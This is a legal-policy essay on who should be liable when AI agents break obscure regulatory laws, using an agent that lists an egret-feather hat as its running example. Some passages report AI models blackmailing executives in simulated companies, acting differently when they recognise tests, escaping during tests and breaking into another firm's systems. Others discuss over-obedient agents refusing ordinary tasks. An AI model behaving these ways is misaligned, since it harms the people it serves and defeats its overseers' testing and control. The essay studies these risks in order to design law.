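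That reply works for rules the agent could find and apply to the item. It is less convincing when legality depends on something only the user knows, such as whether her aunt had a permit or where she bought a carved tusk. The user may be able to prevent that breach most easily, and making the developer pay would give her less reason to tell the truth. A legislature could excuse the developer where the user had withheld a relevant fact. But courts would then have to decide whether the agent should have asked about the tusk, which would bring back much of the inquiry into reasonable care that a no-fault rule is supposed to avoid.

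## The case for liability with a defence of reasonable precautions

Some lawyers would hold a firm liable when its AI agent causes serious harm or breaks the law, unless the firm can prove that it took reasonable precautions. Some defendants already have this kind of defence under food and pollution law.

Supporters of the defence argue on moral grounds that a criminal conviction should depend on fault, because it condemns a defendant as well as costing it money. If courts convict both a developer that tested its agent thoroughly and a rival that tested nothing, customers cannot tell from the convictions which firm behaved badly. Firms may then treat convictions as an ordinary business expense.

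Supporters also argue that a firm should have to prove that it took care, because it holds the test results and other evidence. In *R v Davies* (2002), the English Court of Appeal upheld a similar rule that employers charged with endangering workers must prove they did everything reasonably practicable. One of its reasons was that employers are better placed to know what they did.

A defence can also encourage more precautions than a penalty that applies regardless of care. Suppose a developer expects to pay $300,000 a year in penalties for its agent's illegal listings, and a filter costing $200,000 a year would halve them. If the penalties apply regardless of care, the filter saves the developer only $150,000, so it won't buy the filter. If the filter would establish a defence, it saves the full $300,000, so the developer will buy it. This is an improvement only if the filter prevents more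 harm than it costs. If the listings do $1 million of harm and officials miss most of them, the filter prevents $500,000 of harm for $200,000. But if the harm is only $300,000, equal to the penalties, the filter prevents just $150,000 of harm, and a court should not require it. A defence therefore helps most when penalties are too low, and it relies on courts to recognise which precautions are worthwhile.

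### The British offence of failing to prevent fraud

The main model is British. In 2010, Parliament made it an offence for a company to fail to prevent bribery. Section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 extended the approach to fraud, with effect from 1 September 2025.

Suppose a salesman at a large car dealership winds back the mileage on used cars. To convict the dealership, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he committed one of the fraud offences the Act lists, which usually means proving that he was dishonest. It must also show that he was "associated" with the dealership, as an employee, agent or subsidiary or by performing services for it, and that he intended to benefit the dealership or its clients. It doesn't matter if he cared mainly about his commission, as long as he also meant the dealership to profit. The prosecution does not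 have to show that any director knew about the fraud. The offence applies only to large organisations, meaning those that meet at least two of three tests: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million.

The dealership is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. The penalty is an unlimited fine.

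The Home Office's November 2024 guidance on reasonable procedures sets out six principles: commitment from senior managers, risk assessment, procedures proportionate to the risk, due diligence on the people who act for the organisation, communication and training, and regular monitoring and review. Following or departing from the guidance does not by itself settle whether an organisation has a defence, but the Home Office warns that it will rarely be reasonable not to have assessed the risk at all.

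Section 199 would not apply to a fraud that an AI agent carried out by itself, because the associate has to be a person and the fraud offences require a human state of mind. To use this model for AI, a legislature would have to base the offence on something software can do instead of on a person's dishonesty.

### Slabe's offence for AI developers

Slabe proposed such a change in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold, and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Using a system internally would count as deploying it, so the offence would cover agents that escaped during a test. The developer would avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent its system from causing such harm, or from materially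 assisting or encouraging it.

The offence would avoid the problems that Slabe sees in treating an AI system's acts as the company's own. The company's safeguards would matter, and nobody would have to infer a state of mind from a pattern of incidents. Prosecutors would not have to fit the system's behaviour into the definition of hacking, fraud or any other crime. They would prove the harm and its connection to the system, and the trial would then focus on the company's precautions. Slabe describes this as, in substance, a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed.

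He accepts strict liability for some purposes. He is sympathetic to Weil's proposal for no-fault compensation, and thinks a regulator could penalise a developer for missing a reporting deadline regardless of its state of mind. But he argues that convicting a company of a serious crime when it could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express. He also points out that activities subject to strict liability usually have narrow benefits. Society loses little if the law discourages some transport of nuclear waste, whereas AI has many valuable uses. That argument is weaker for a specific dangerous use of AI, which a legislature could single out for stricter treatment.

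Slabe prefers a criminal offence to damages alone because, after a conviction, a court can do more than order payment. It might require the company to withdraw a model, or put the company on probation and supervise its compliance programme. He expects few convictions and hopes mainly to change how companies behave.

Slabe's American precedents support part of his proposal by showing that the law can punish a company for poor safeguards. Congress has made it a crime for a bank wilfully to fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, and TD Bank pleaded guilty to offences of this kind in 2024. However, because the failure must be wilful, the government has to prove a guilty mind, whereas Slabe would make the company prove that it took care.

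The proposal applies only to a company that both developed and deployed the system, so it would not cover the house-clearance firm, which only uses an agent. It would not cover the sale of the hat either, because that sale causes no measurable harm.

### Judging an agent that has no intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, give a more general reason for concentrating on precautions in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that AI programs do not have intentions as people do, so laws that make liability depend on intention could in effect give immunity to anyone who acts through a program. They would judge AI agents by objective standards, which depend on how an actor behaved rather than what it had in mind, and would hold the people and companies that design, deploy and use the agents responsible for meeting those standards.

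In many settings, courts already judge people by their conduct rather than their intentions. A driver who causes a crash cannot avoid paying damages by showing that he meant well. Ayres and Balkin argue that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

Their argument does not by itself establish that a careful firm should have a defence, because they count both strict liability and reasonable care as objective standards. It also matters less for the feather misdemeanour, which never depended on intention. But it answers the objection that a court cannot call software careless unless software has a mind, because the court can compare what the agent did with what it should have done.

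Mihailis Diamantis, who proposed treating an AI system's acts as the acts of its company, has also suggested a way to make this comparison. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), a report on a meeting of lawyers and computer scientists, quotes his test. An AI system behaves unreasonably if it causes injury at a higher rate than the combined rate for all actors, human and AI, doing the same kind of thing. For regulatory offences, the court would have to count breaches instead of injuries.

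Suppose human sellers wrongly list protected feathers in 30 of every thousand sales of old hats, and AI agents do so in 10 on average. If people and agents each make half the sales, the combined rate is 20 per thousand, so an agent with a rate of 15 passes. If agents make 90% of the sales, the combined rate falls to 12 and the same agent fails. The standard becomes stricter as agents replace less careful people, even if the law's wording doesn't change.

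However, the test works badly if one product dominates the market. An agent that makes nearly all the sales will have a rate close to the average, because it largely determines the average. If it made every sale, it could never fail the test, even if it listed many protected feathers. The result also depends on how a court defines the activity. An agent might have an excellent record at selling clothes but a terrible one at selling feathered hats. The test would work best for common activities with many competing sellers, but most obscure rules apply to other activities.

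The legal scholar Karni Chagal-Feferkorn would assess the agent and its developer separately. As Lawfare summarises her proposal, the more reasonably the agent behaved, the less the law would demand of its developer. This might spare a developer a long inquiry when its agent made an understandable mistake. But an agent's behaviour depends largely on how the developer built and tested it, so the two assessments overlap. An agent may also behave sensibly in one case by luck, so a court should not infer from that case that the developer was careful.

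### How much obscure law should a reasonable agent know?

To apply a reasonable care standard to the hat, a court would have to decide how much wildlife law the agent should have known. Few lay people know that old egret feathers are illegal to sell. If the agent had to know no more than they do, its developer would nearly always have a defence, and the ban would have little effect on sales by agents. A lay standard would also ignore the agent's advantages over its user. Lawfare reports a concern that ordinary human behaviour may be too low a standard, because AI can and should outperform humans at many tasks.

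A dealer in antique costume probably would know the rule. The law of negligence sometimes expects an amateur to show the skill that a task requires. In *Wells v Cooper* (1958), a householder fitted a door handle that later came off in a visitor's hand. The English Court of Appeal held him to the standard of a reasonably competent carpenter doing a small domestic job, though not that of a professional working under contract, and found that he had met it. By analogy, an agent that undertakes to sell antique clothes should know the main rules for selling them.

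This standard is very demanding for a general-purpose agent. The niece's agent might sell a hat, a shotgun and a bottle of prescription tablets in one afternoon, and no human dealer specialises in all three. A developer could argue that nobody can be an expert in everything. A prosecutor could answer that the developer chose to offer an agent that sells everything and could have excluded goods it was not prepared to check.

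The best standard is probably to hold the agent to what a quick, competent search would have shown. The agent would not have to know the rule in advance, but it would have to look it up where the item gave it reason to. Software can do this easily, and the standard separates rules that are obscure only because few people have looked for them from rules that are hard to find. A search about selling egret feathers quickly turns up the Fish and Wildlife Service's guidance. The labelling rule for toy marbles is harder to find, so a missing label would be easier to excuse.

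It is hard to decide what should prompt an agent to search for relevant law. An agent that recognises a feather has a reason to look for wildlife law, but a marble gives it no obvious reason to search. Searching before every sale would solve this if searches were accurate and nearly free. Otherwise, the developer would need a list of warning signs, such as animal parts, medicines, weapons, chemicals and goods that cross a border. A court could then ask whether the list was sensible when the developer wrote it and whether the developer updated it after learning of mistakes. Judges and juries are used to deciding such questions about conduct.

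### The bills in Congress and a Florida proposal

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, to create separate liability tests for operators, who put agents to work, and developers. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Both could face civil and criminal liability, and Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

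Roll Call describes the tests differently, as liability for reckless design by AI firms and reckless deployment by users. The difference matters because a reckless developer is aware of the risk, whereas one that merely "should have known" may never have thought about it. If 葉's account is right, a developer could be convicted for negligence, which is unusual for an offence with serious penalties. It makes some sense to expect more of developers than of operators, since developers can test what an agent can do before anyone uses it. The Australian whose agent allegedly hacked a gym's booking system would probably not be liable under the operator test if he had no idea it would do so, but the developer would have to worry about whether its safeguards were reasonable.

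The bill covers only hacking, so it would not affect the hat. The published accounts do not mention a reversed burden of proof, so prosecutors would presumably have to prove that the developer's safeguards were inadequate. Reports conflict on whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had, but a day later LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they had announced plans to do so.

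Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin had already introduced the AI LEAD Act in the US Senate in late September 2025. The civil bill combines negligence with liability for defects. Under the bill, a claimant alleging negligent design would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. A claimant alleging a failure to warn would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it.

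The bill's strict liability claim for defective products would succeed even if the developer had "exercised all possible care". The bill requires proof of an alternative design only for the negligence claim. Unless courts read a similar requirement into the strict liability claim, lawyers would have an obvious reason to prefer that claim, and a developer's record of careful testing would be much less useful than one would expect from the negligence provisions.

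The definition of harm includes financial injury, so if a court fined the niece over the hat, she could argue that a reasonable alternative agent would have paused before listing an animal product, or that a general notice about local laws was not an adequate warning. She would still have to persuade the court to let her pass a criminal fine on to someone else.

The house-clearance firm would have more protection. A business that uses an AI system would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, or if the developer was insolvent or otherwise beyond the court's reach. Developers could not use their contracts to waive claims under the bill or unreasonably limit their liability. According to the sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*,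 the bill would apply to lawsuits filed after enactment even if the harm happened earlier. This would help existing victims, but it could not affect the precautions developers took before the harm.

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory* (2025) argued that the AI LEAD Act and another of Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. Congress has not enacted the AI LEAD Act. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

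A Florida proposal from September 2026 would extend the law on aiding and abetting to AI firms. If it still required conscious participation in someone else's offence, it would mainly affect firms that knew what a particular user was doing. If it removed that requirement and gave firms no defence for taking precautions, it would in effect impose liability without fault.

### Would a record of checking help in the feather case?

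The current bird Act has no due diligence defence, so a record of checking would not prevent a misdemeanour conviction. A Canadian due diligence defence might not help either. In *Molis v. The Queen* (1980), a man charged with making a restricted drug said he had not known that it had recently become illegal. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the defence covers care in complying with a legal duty, but not care in finding out whether a prohibition exists or what it means. The defence could therefore cover an agent that carefully examined the plumes and mistook them for chicken feathers, but not one that recognised them and misread the law despite taking care.

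A legislature that wanted to reward developers for having their agents check the law would have to say so in the statute. An offence of failing to prevent breaches could do this, because finding out what the law requires is an obvious way to avoid breaking it. Suppose Congress made a developer guilty when its agent offered protected wildlife for sale, unless the developer had taken reasonable precautions. If the agent's log showed that it identified egret feathers on a hat and posted the listing without searching for the relevant law, the developer would need a good explanation. It would have a much stronger defence if the agent had searched official sources but applied an exemption that did not cover the hat. Even then, the developer would have to show that it had tested how accurately the agent read regulations. The defence exists for cases like a single mistake by a well-tested system,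 but the same mistake repeated for thousands of users would suggest that nobody was checking the agent's work.

Asking the niece would be a limited precaution. If the agent wrote "Is this item legal to sell?", it would pass the problem to someone who knew less than it did. It would be more useful for the agent to tell her that the plumes appeared to be egret, that federal law bans their sale and that she could keep the hat. If she then ordered the agent to sell the hat and it complied, the developer could show that the agent had warned her, but the agent would still have carried out a sale it knew was illegal. Refusing to post the listing would have been an easy and more effective precaution.

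The niece would also need her own defence, because an offence aimed at developers would not stop the government from charging her with the existing misdemeanour. The argument for making defendants prove that they took care is much weaker in her case, because the developer probably holds the records of what her agent searched for and how it was tested. It would be fairer to excuse her if she gave an ordinary instruction, reasonably believed that her agent checked the law, and did not ignore a warning. The law could require the prosecution to disprove this defence once she had produced some evidence for it, or require the developer to give her the records.

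### Objections and replies

A company may collect policies and training certificates that look good in court but prevent few offences. British juries do not always find such documents sufficient. In 2018, a jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment company, of failing to prevent bribery, although the company argued that its financial controls and general policies on honest dealing were adequate for its size. One conviction is weak evidence about how the defence works in general, especially since the company was already dormant and the judge imposed no punishment.

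An AI agent's precautions should be easier to test than a company's ethics policy. An investigator could give the agent photographs of a hundred old hats, some with protected feathers, and count how many it listed. Nobody can test a sales team this directly afterwards. But the developer would have to preserve the version of the agent that made the listing, and might train a later version to pass familiar tests. AI systems may also behave differently when they recognise a test. LaCasse reports that Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, told senators in September 2026 that models were becoming better at recognising tests. Investigators should therefore compare test results with a sample of real listings.

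Another objection is that the industry would set its own standard. If no developer checks wildlife law, each can say that it did what everyone else does. Research discussed in Lawfare suggests that juries might accept this defence. When judging whether omitting a precaution was negligent, jurors gave much more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost or effectiveness. Language models showed the same tendency, so asking a model what is reasonable would not solve the problem.

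Courts have long been able to reject an industry's standards as inadequate. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for losing barges in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios that could have received weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry might have been too slow to adopt a useful device. Legislators could write that principle into a statute for juries to apply, or a regulator could publish minimum checks for agents that sell regulated goods. The regulator would need to revise them often, since checks may become much easier to run within a year.

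The most serious objection for minor offences is the cost of a trial. Experts would have to examine the developer's tests, explain how the agent worked and argue about which other safeguards were available. That expense might be justified after an attack on a hospital, but not over the sale of one hat, for which the maximum fine is $15,000. The rule would also favour large developers, which could afford both better precautions and better evidence of them. Britain deals with part of this problem by exempting smaller organisations from the fraud offence, but a small developer's agent can offer as many illegal feathers for sale as a large developer's.

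A legislature could reduce the cost by letting a regulator bring one case over a pattern of breaches instead of prosecuting each listing. If an agent had listed 5,000 protected items in a year, the regulator could examine a sample, ask the developer for its tests and impose a civil penalty, which the developer could appeal in court. The developer would still have a defence if it had taken reasonable precautions, and the cost of investigating those precautions would be spread over all 5,000 listings. A single mistake would usually go unpunished, as it does now.

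## The case for building agents to obey the law

Liability rules take effect only after an agent has listed the hat. Another approach is to build agents that refuse to list it. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article in the *Fordham Law Review* by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, makes the fullest argument for this. It argues that agents should serve their users loyally but refuse illegal orders, and refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The niece's order to sell the contents of a house was innocent, so her agent would have had to notice that one step in carrying it out was illegal.

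O'Keefe and colleagues contrast a law-following agent with what they call an AI henchman, which obeys the law only when breaking it would be bad for its user. A henchman may look law-abiding much of the time, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop would be far worse for him than a late delivery. But a henchman will break any law when it expects to get away with it, and it could reasonably expect to get away with selling one old hat. They think people would buy henchmen if developers sold them, since every legal constraint makes an agent a little less useful to its user.

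Earlier writers on this idea mostly imagined programmers translating a few statutes into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can read a statute as written and look up new ones. This matters for obscure offences, because programmers would not have thought to give a house-clearance agent the rules on duck feathers.

### Duties without rights

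It is currently hard to say that an AI agent has broken the law, because the law places duties on persons and an agent is not a person. O'Keefe and colleagues propose making agents "legal actors", which means the law would treat an agent's actions as its own and place duties on it, without making it a person or giving it any rights. They argue that rights and duties don't have to go together, since young children have many rights and few duties. They also respond to the objection that an agent is only a tool. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, they say, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

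A simpler alternative is to call an agent's act illegal whenever a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. O'Keefe objects that this comparison will become harder to apply as agents do things no human could do, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once. It also fails for laws written only for AI. If Congress required agents to check the regulations before listing any animal product, no human could break that rule. For existing strict liability offences, though, the simpler approach works nearly as well, because a court would not have to imagine what a human in the agent's position would have been thinking.

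Placing a duty on the agent leaves open what happens when the agent breaches it, since software has no money and cannot go to prison. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, points out that the law already deals with bodies that are not legal persons. In Spain, people can sue investment funds and associations of flat owners that lack legal personality, and authorities can fine them. Britain's authorised unit trusts are similar. A regulator could take fines from an agent's own fund, perhaps a deposit of computing credit, and withdraw the agent's licence after repeated breaches. This would work, but somebody has to put money into the fund, and if that is the developer, fining the agent is an indirect way of fining the developer.

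Some participants in the workshop whose proceedings Lawfare published in May 2026 doubted that a court could fairly decide whether an agent had breached a duty unless the agent had some rights, such as the right to a lawyer, to appeal and to raise a defence. The proceedings accept this point but suggest that agents would still need many fewer rights than people have.

O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that existing liability rules should change. If the agent listed the hat in breach of its own duty, the government could still charge the niece with the misdemeanour, so the new duty would help her only if it stopped the listing.

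### Why penalties may come too late

O'Keefe and colleagues see a role for damages and fines but would not rely on them where the stakes are high. Officials may find it difficult or expensive to detect what an agent has done, especially if the agent deceives people. Victims may struggle to prove that the agent caused their loss, and a company may not have enough money to pay. An agent also has no fear of prison, so it lacks the personal reason a human official has to refuse an illegal order.

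In their strongest example, nobody can sue the state. A prison warden forges a doctor's note so that a prisoner will miss his medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue a human warden personally, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI agent, there is no person to sue, and the prisoner gets nothing. They would therefore require a government to show that an agent reliably follows the law before giving it a job like this.

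They add that lawmakers have never relied on punishment alone to control artificial bodies such as companies. States grant company charters only for lawful purposes, courts can dissolve a company that keeps breaking the law, and directors breach their duties if they deliberately make a company break the law.

Only part of this reasoning applies to the hat. Officials miss nearly all such listings, so the argument about detection holds in full. But the niece has no immunity, and nobody would dispute who posted the listing. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure whether the law should require law-following agents outside government and other high-stakes settings. For private developers, they consider lighter rules, such as requiring them to disclose which laws their agents are told to follow and the results of any tests of how reliably the agents do so. If the niece had read such a disclosure, she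 could have learned whether her agent checked wildlife law.

The workshop proceedings add a reason to doubt that penalties will change how private firms behave. Developers and deployers insure themselves against claims, so liability makes them more careful only if insurers can price the risks accurately or help to reduce them. In cybersecurity, a similar field, insurance does not seem to have improved security practices much. This argument is stronger against relying on civil damages than on criminal fines, which insurers often refuse to cover or are not allowed to cover.

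### Which laws, and how strictly

O'Keefe and colleagues care most that agents obey foundational laws, such as the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, though they are uncertain where the list should end. They do not call for perfect obedience to every law, which they think may well be too burdensome to require, and they point out that it matters much more for an agent to refrain from murder than from jaywalking. The feather ban would probably not make the list, even though a seller can go to prison for breaking it. Neither would most strict liability offences. Yet people most need an agent's help with these laws, because nearly everyone already knows that murder is illegal.

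The agent also needs a way to decide what an unclear law requires. If it relied on its own reading, it might reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would decide. The prediction should leave out anything that does not affect whether the conduct is legal, such as the chance of bribing the judge, hiding the evidence or obtaining a pardon.

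The chance of being prosecuted belongs on the same list. An agent that predicted what would actually happen to the niece would correctly expect no consequences, while one that predicted how a court would rule if someone brought the case would have to conclude that she was guilty. Predicting courts is also a weak guide to rules that hardly ever reach one. O'Keefe and colleagues have in mind rules that bind the executive branch, but the same problem can arise with an obscure regulatory offence that prosecutors almost never charge.

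They think an agent should probably sometimes do things that it predicts may be illegal under some laws. It can be hard to tell how a law applies to particular facts, legislators sometimes write rules more broadly than they expect anyone to enforce them, and some disobedience is probably necessary for the law to develop.

They also think an agent should sometimes consult a human lawyer. But consulting one on every legal question would make agents far less efficient and the proposal less attractive. Suppose the house contains 400 items and a quarter of them raise a legal question. If a lawyer charged $50 per question, the niece would pay $5,000, which may be more than everything in the house is worth. Asking the niece instead would be free, but she knows less about feathers than her agent does. A lawyer's advice makes more economic sense for the developer, which could ask once about old hats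 and use the answer for every customer.

### Breaking a law without noticing it

According to O'Keefe and colleagues, a law-following agent refrains from actions that it believes would violate a law it has to follow. Such an agent will seldom do anything that would be theft or fraud if a person did it, because those crimes require dishonesty and the agent can refuse whatever it recognises as dishonest. This approach is much less effective against strict liability offences. An agent that sees only an old hat recognises nothing to refuse, so it posts the listing and completes the offence while still fitting the definition of a law-following agent.

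Their answer to another objection makes this problem worse. Critics say that an agent cannot break most criminal laws because it has no mental states. O'Keefe and colleagues reply, among other things, that lawmakers could look only at what the agent does. An agent would comply with a ban on deceptive trading if it never made a false or misleading statement to obtain someone's property, whatever it knew or intended. This turns a crime that requires knowledge into something very like a strict liability offence for the agent, which could then fail the test through an honest mistake. They also suggest a milder test, which the agent would fail only if a reasonable person with its information and abilities would have expected the harmful result. An agent would nearly always pass that test in the hat example, because there is so little harm to expect.

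They accept that even law-following agents will occasionally break the law, and they treat liability for those breaches as a separate question. They propose duties for people who develop, possess, deploy or use agents that are not law-following. The niece's agent is not a henchman, since it would have refused to list the hat if it had known the rule. Whether it counts as law-following depends on what an agent that does not know the law must do to qualify.

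Obeying the law could mean never breaching it. An agent could meet this standard only by refusing every sale that it could not prove to be legal. For example, whether a carved tusk is legal to sell may depend on when and where it was bought, and if nobody knows, the agent would have to refuse. It would refuse many harmless sales for the same reason. Refusing does not guarantee compliance either, because some offences are failures to act. An agent that stops work on a customs form because it is unsure of one entry may miss the filing deadline.

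Following the law could instead mean taking reasonable steps to find it. A 2024 draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI took roughly this view when it defined "lawlessness" as acting "without reasonable regard to legal duties" that a person in a similar position would have. Participants at the workshop were also drawn to reasonableness. Many laws already use this standard, so an agent able to behave reasonably, in the legal sense, would comply with a good part of the law. However, the bird Act's misdemeanour does not use it. If an agent searched carefully but misread an exemption, it could meet the standard and the niece would still be guilty.

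A third possibility is to keep the estimated risk of a breach below a set limit, say 1%. The agent looks at the hat, thinks of no relevant law and puts the risk at 0.1%, so it posts the listing. The estimate is low only because the agent does not know what it is missing. It would do better to start from the record of similar sales. If an audit had found that 4% of old clothes with feathers were illegal to sell, the agent should start at 4%, which is over the limit, and investigate. Finding that the plumes came from an ostrich, which the Act does not protect, would lower the risk enough for it to list the hat, while finding that they came from an egret would raise the risk to nearly 100%, and it would refuse.

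This method has dangers too. An agent that made ten million sales, each with a true risk just under 1%, would break the law nearly 100,000 times while staying within its limit. It might also base its estimates on facts about the user that it ought to ignore. The workshop proceedings give the example of an agent that learns that men commit more violent crime than women, and so refuses a man something it would do for a woman. Someone also has to choose the limit, and a user will usually want a higher one than the public would, particularly for laws that nobody enforces. The limit must at least apply to the risk of breaking the law and not to the risk of being caught, or the agent would break the law for its user whenever it was unlikely to be caught.

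The most workable version probably combines a search with a limit on risk. The agent would search until the risk fell below the limit, and would refuse or ask a human if it could not get the risk that low. The limit could be lower for prescription medicines than for toy marbles. Such an agent would still break some laws, and the user would still be liable where an offence has no defence of due care. If the agent kept the risk for each hat to one in a thousand, roughly one seller in a thousand would commit the misdemeanour.

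### If agents obeyed every rule

The opposite worry is that agents might follow the law too well. People often resent perfect enforcement, even of laws they support. The workshop proceedings mention a traffic camera in Zurich that the city scrapped after it produced millions in fines. They also discuss the European Union's data-protection rules, which regulators enforce selectively. If software checked every website, provisions that had rarely mattered would begin to matter, although legislators never intended such aggressive enforcement.

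The bird Act also depends on discretion in enforcement, because the *FMC* judges left it to prosecutors to spare people whose windows birds fly into. An agent has no such discretion unless somebody gives it some. If it took the judges' reading of the Act seriously, it might refuse to order a large window or to help a teacher post a moulted feather to a colleague. Users who met a few such foolish refusals would soon look for a less scrupulous agent.

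However, comparing obedience with enforcement can mislead. The Zurich camera cost people money, whereas an agent that refuses to list a hat takes nothing. The niece can keep the hat or list it herself. She loses convenience but is spared a small risk of prosecution. Over-obedient agents are therefore less oppressive than over-zealous police, at least while people can easily act without an agent. If most marketplaces came to deal mainly with agents, a refusal would be much closer to a ban.

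One remedy is to let agents ignore laws that are obsolete or that nobody expects to be enforced, but someone has to choose those laws. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer agents that follow the law to agents that follow their developers' values, partly because elected legislatures make the law and courts can settle disputes about it. They mention the controversy in early 2024, when Google's Gemini model produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943 and critics accused AI companies of building their politics into their products. If a developer could tell its agents to disregard the feather ban because it considered the ban out of date, the agents would again be following the developer's values. A legislature could publish a list of laws that agents need not follow strictly, but it would be admitting that it did not mean some of its own laws, and repealing or narrowing them would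 be more honest.

Obedient agents would also magnify judicial mistakes. If one judge read a statute too broadly, every agent might change its behaviour the next day. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes about the law that governs such agents to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country. This would reduce the influence of any one judge's eccentric views, but it would not help with a bad statute that the judges read correctly.

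### Compliance for show

Hernandez Delgado accepts that the law could place duties on agents but doubts that developers can build agents that reliably fulfil them. She mainly fears "performative compliance", in which an agent behaves lawfully during tests because it has learned what the testers want, but behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching. She cites experiments in which AI models given harmless tasks inside simulated companies blackmailed executives, sometimes despite instructions that forbade it. She argues that if an agent will override a direct instruction when it has a strong enough reason, replacing that instruction with "obey the law" will not make it more reliable.

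She also asks whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter may look for loopholes. Following the spirit means working out what the law is for, which requires moral and social judgement. In her view, this brings back the disagreements about values that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid.

Their article anticipates much of this. They say that agents will not follow the law by default and that no known training method guarantees it, which is one reason they want tests before deployment in government. Hernandez Delgado would answer that an agent might learn to pass those tests. On interpretation, they reply that people disagree about the law too, but that law has recognised sources and courts that can give a final answer, and ethics has neither. They do not say that following the law should be the only constraint on an agent, or that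 an agent should never reason about morality. They acknowledge that someone would need a way to distinguish an agent's honest interpretation of the law from a rationalisation, and leave that problem to future research.

Performative compliance is a serious concern for fraud or hacking, where an agent may gain something by cheating. It is a smaller concern for the hat, because the agent gains nothing by hiding its views and is more likely to fail by never thinking about egrets at all. Following the spirit of the law can also go wrong here. An agent that asked what the feather ban was for might decide that it protects living egrets, and that selling the hat is harmless because its egrets died more than a century ago. But the ban covers old feathers too. For many regulatory offences, a seller can stay out of trouble only by following the letter of the law. The spirit is useful when a literal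 reading would block something as ordinary as ordering a window.

Hernandez Delgado thinks agents will inevitably break the law sometimes, as generally law-abiding people do, and she bases her practical suggestions on that view. She would test agents in varied and hostile conditions, count how often they refuse lawful requests as well as how often they agree to unlawful ones, and repeat the tests after every significant update. Regulators would keep monitoring agents after release and could restrict them or shut them down. She also proposes filling the training data with examples of lawful AI systems, so that a model comes to treat itself as the kind of agent that obeys the law and "seeks authorisation when uncertain". She acknowledges that this has had little meaningful testing, but it is one of the few ideas in this debate aimed at an agent that does not know whether an act is legal, rather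 than one that knowingly breaks the law.

### Rules on how agents are built and supervised

Senator Warner's bill would regulate agents directly, although its main purpose is to help smaller firms compete. *AI AGENT Act*, a short summary from his office, describes a duty of loyalty to the user, strict limits on the use of personal data, and a Federal Trade Commission registry of trusted agents. The Commission could approve new services and quickly curtail those that violated consumers' trust. Agents would also have to make clear to websites that they had valid authorisation.

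A loyal agent can still break the law for its principal, as a henchman does. But lawyers have long understood an agent's duty to obey as covering only lawful instructions, and a human agent must normally pass on facts that the client would want to know. If courts read the bill's duty of loyalty the same way, the agent would have to tell the niece about the egret plumes before listing the hat, but only if it recognised them. The summary lists no duty of escalation, meaning a duty to pause and put a decision to a human before acting. The required authorisation would show a marketplace only that the niece had let the agent use her account, not that she had considered whether the sale was legal.

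Singapore's 2026 governance framework for agentic AI comes closer to requiring escalation. Under it, organisations should choose significant checkpoints at which a human must approve an agent's next action. The framework is non-binding guidance, so a firm would not commit an offence by leaving the checkpoints out. Much would also depend on where a firm put them. The obvious places are before large payments and irreversible actions. A listing for an old hat is neither, because the seller can take it down with one click, but under the bird Act the offence is complete as soon as the listing appears.

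## The case for narrower offences and existing law

Damages, due diligence defences and law-following agents would all leave the feather ban unchanged. Some critics would instead change the ban, or at least how officials enforce it. They think the problem is an offence that can make a criminal of someone who behaved decently, whether she posted the listing herself or left it to an agent. A related view, common in the Trump administration, is that existing law already gives AI developers enough reason to take care, and that new liability rules would do more harm than good.

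### The order against overcriminalisation

President Trump's *Executive Order 14294* (2025), which made agencies list their criminal regulatory offences, takes up the first complaint. It aims to ensure that nobody becomes a criminal by violating a regulation "they have no reason to know exists". It says prosecution is most appropriate for people who know what a regulation requires, or "can be presumed to know", and who choose to break it in a way that causes or risks substantial public harm. The order calls strict liability offences "generally disfavored", a phrase from a 1978 Supreme Court opinion that did not hold such offences invalid. It says agencies enforcing these offences should consider civil or administrative penalties before criminal charges.

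The order also requires agencies to send any proposed strict liability offence to the White House's regulatory reviewers. The text of any new criminal regulation should specify the mental state required for each element. Agencies must update their lists at least once a year, and the order strongly discourages criminal enforcement of any offence not listed. Immigration and national security rules are exempt.

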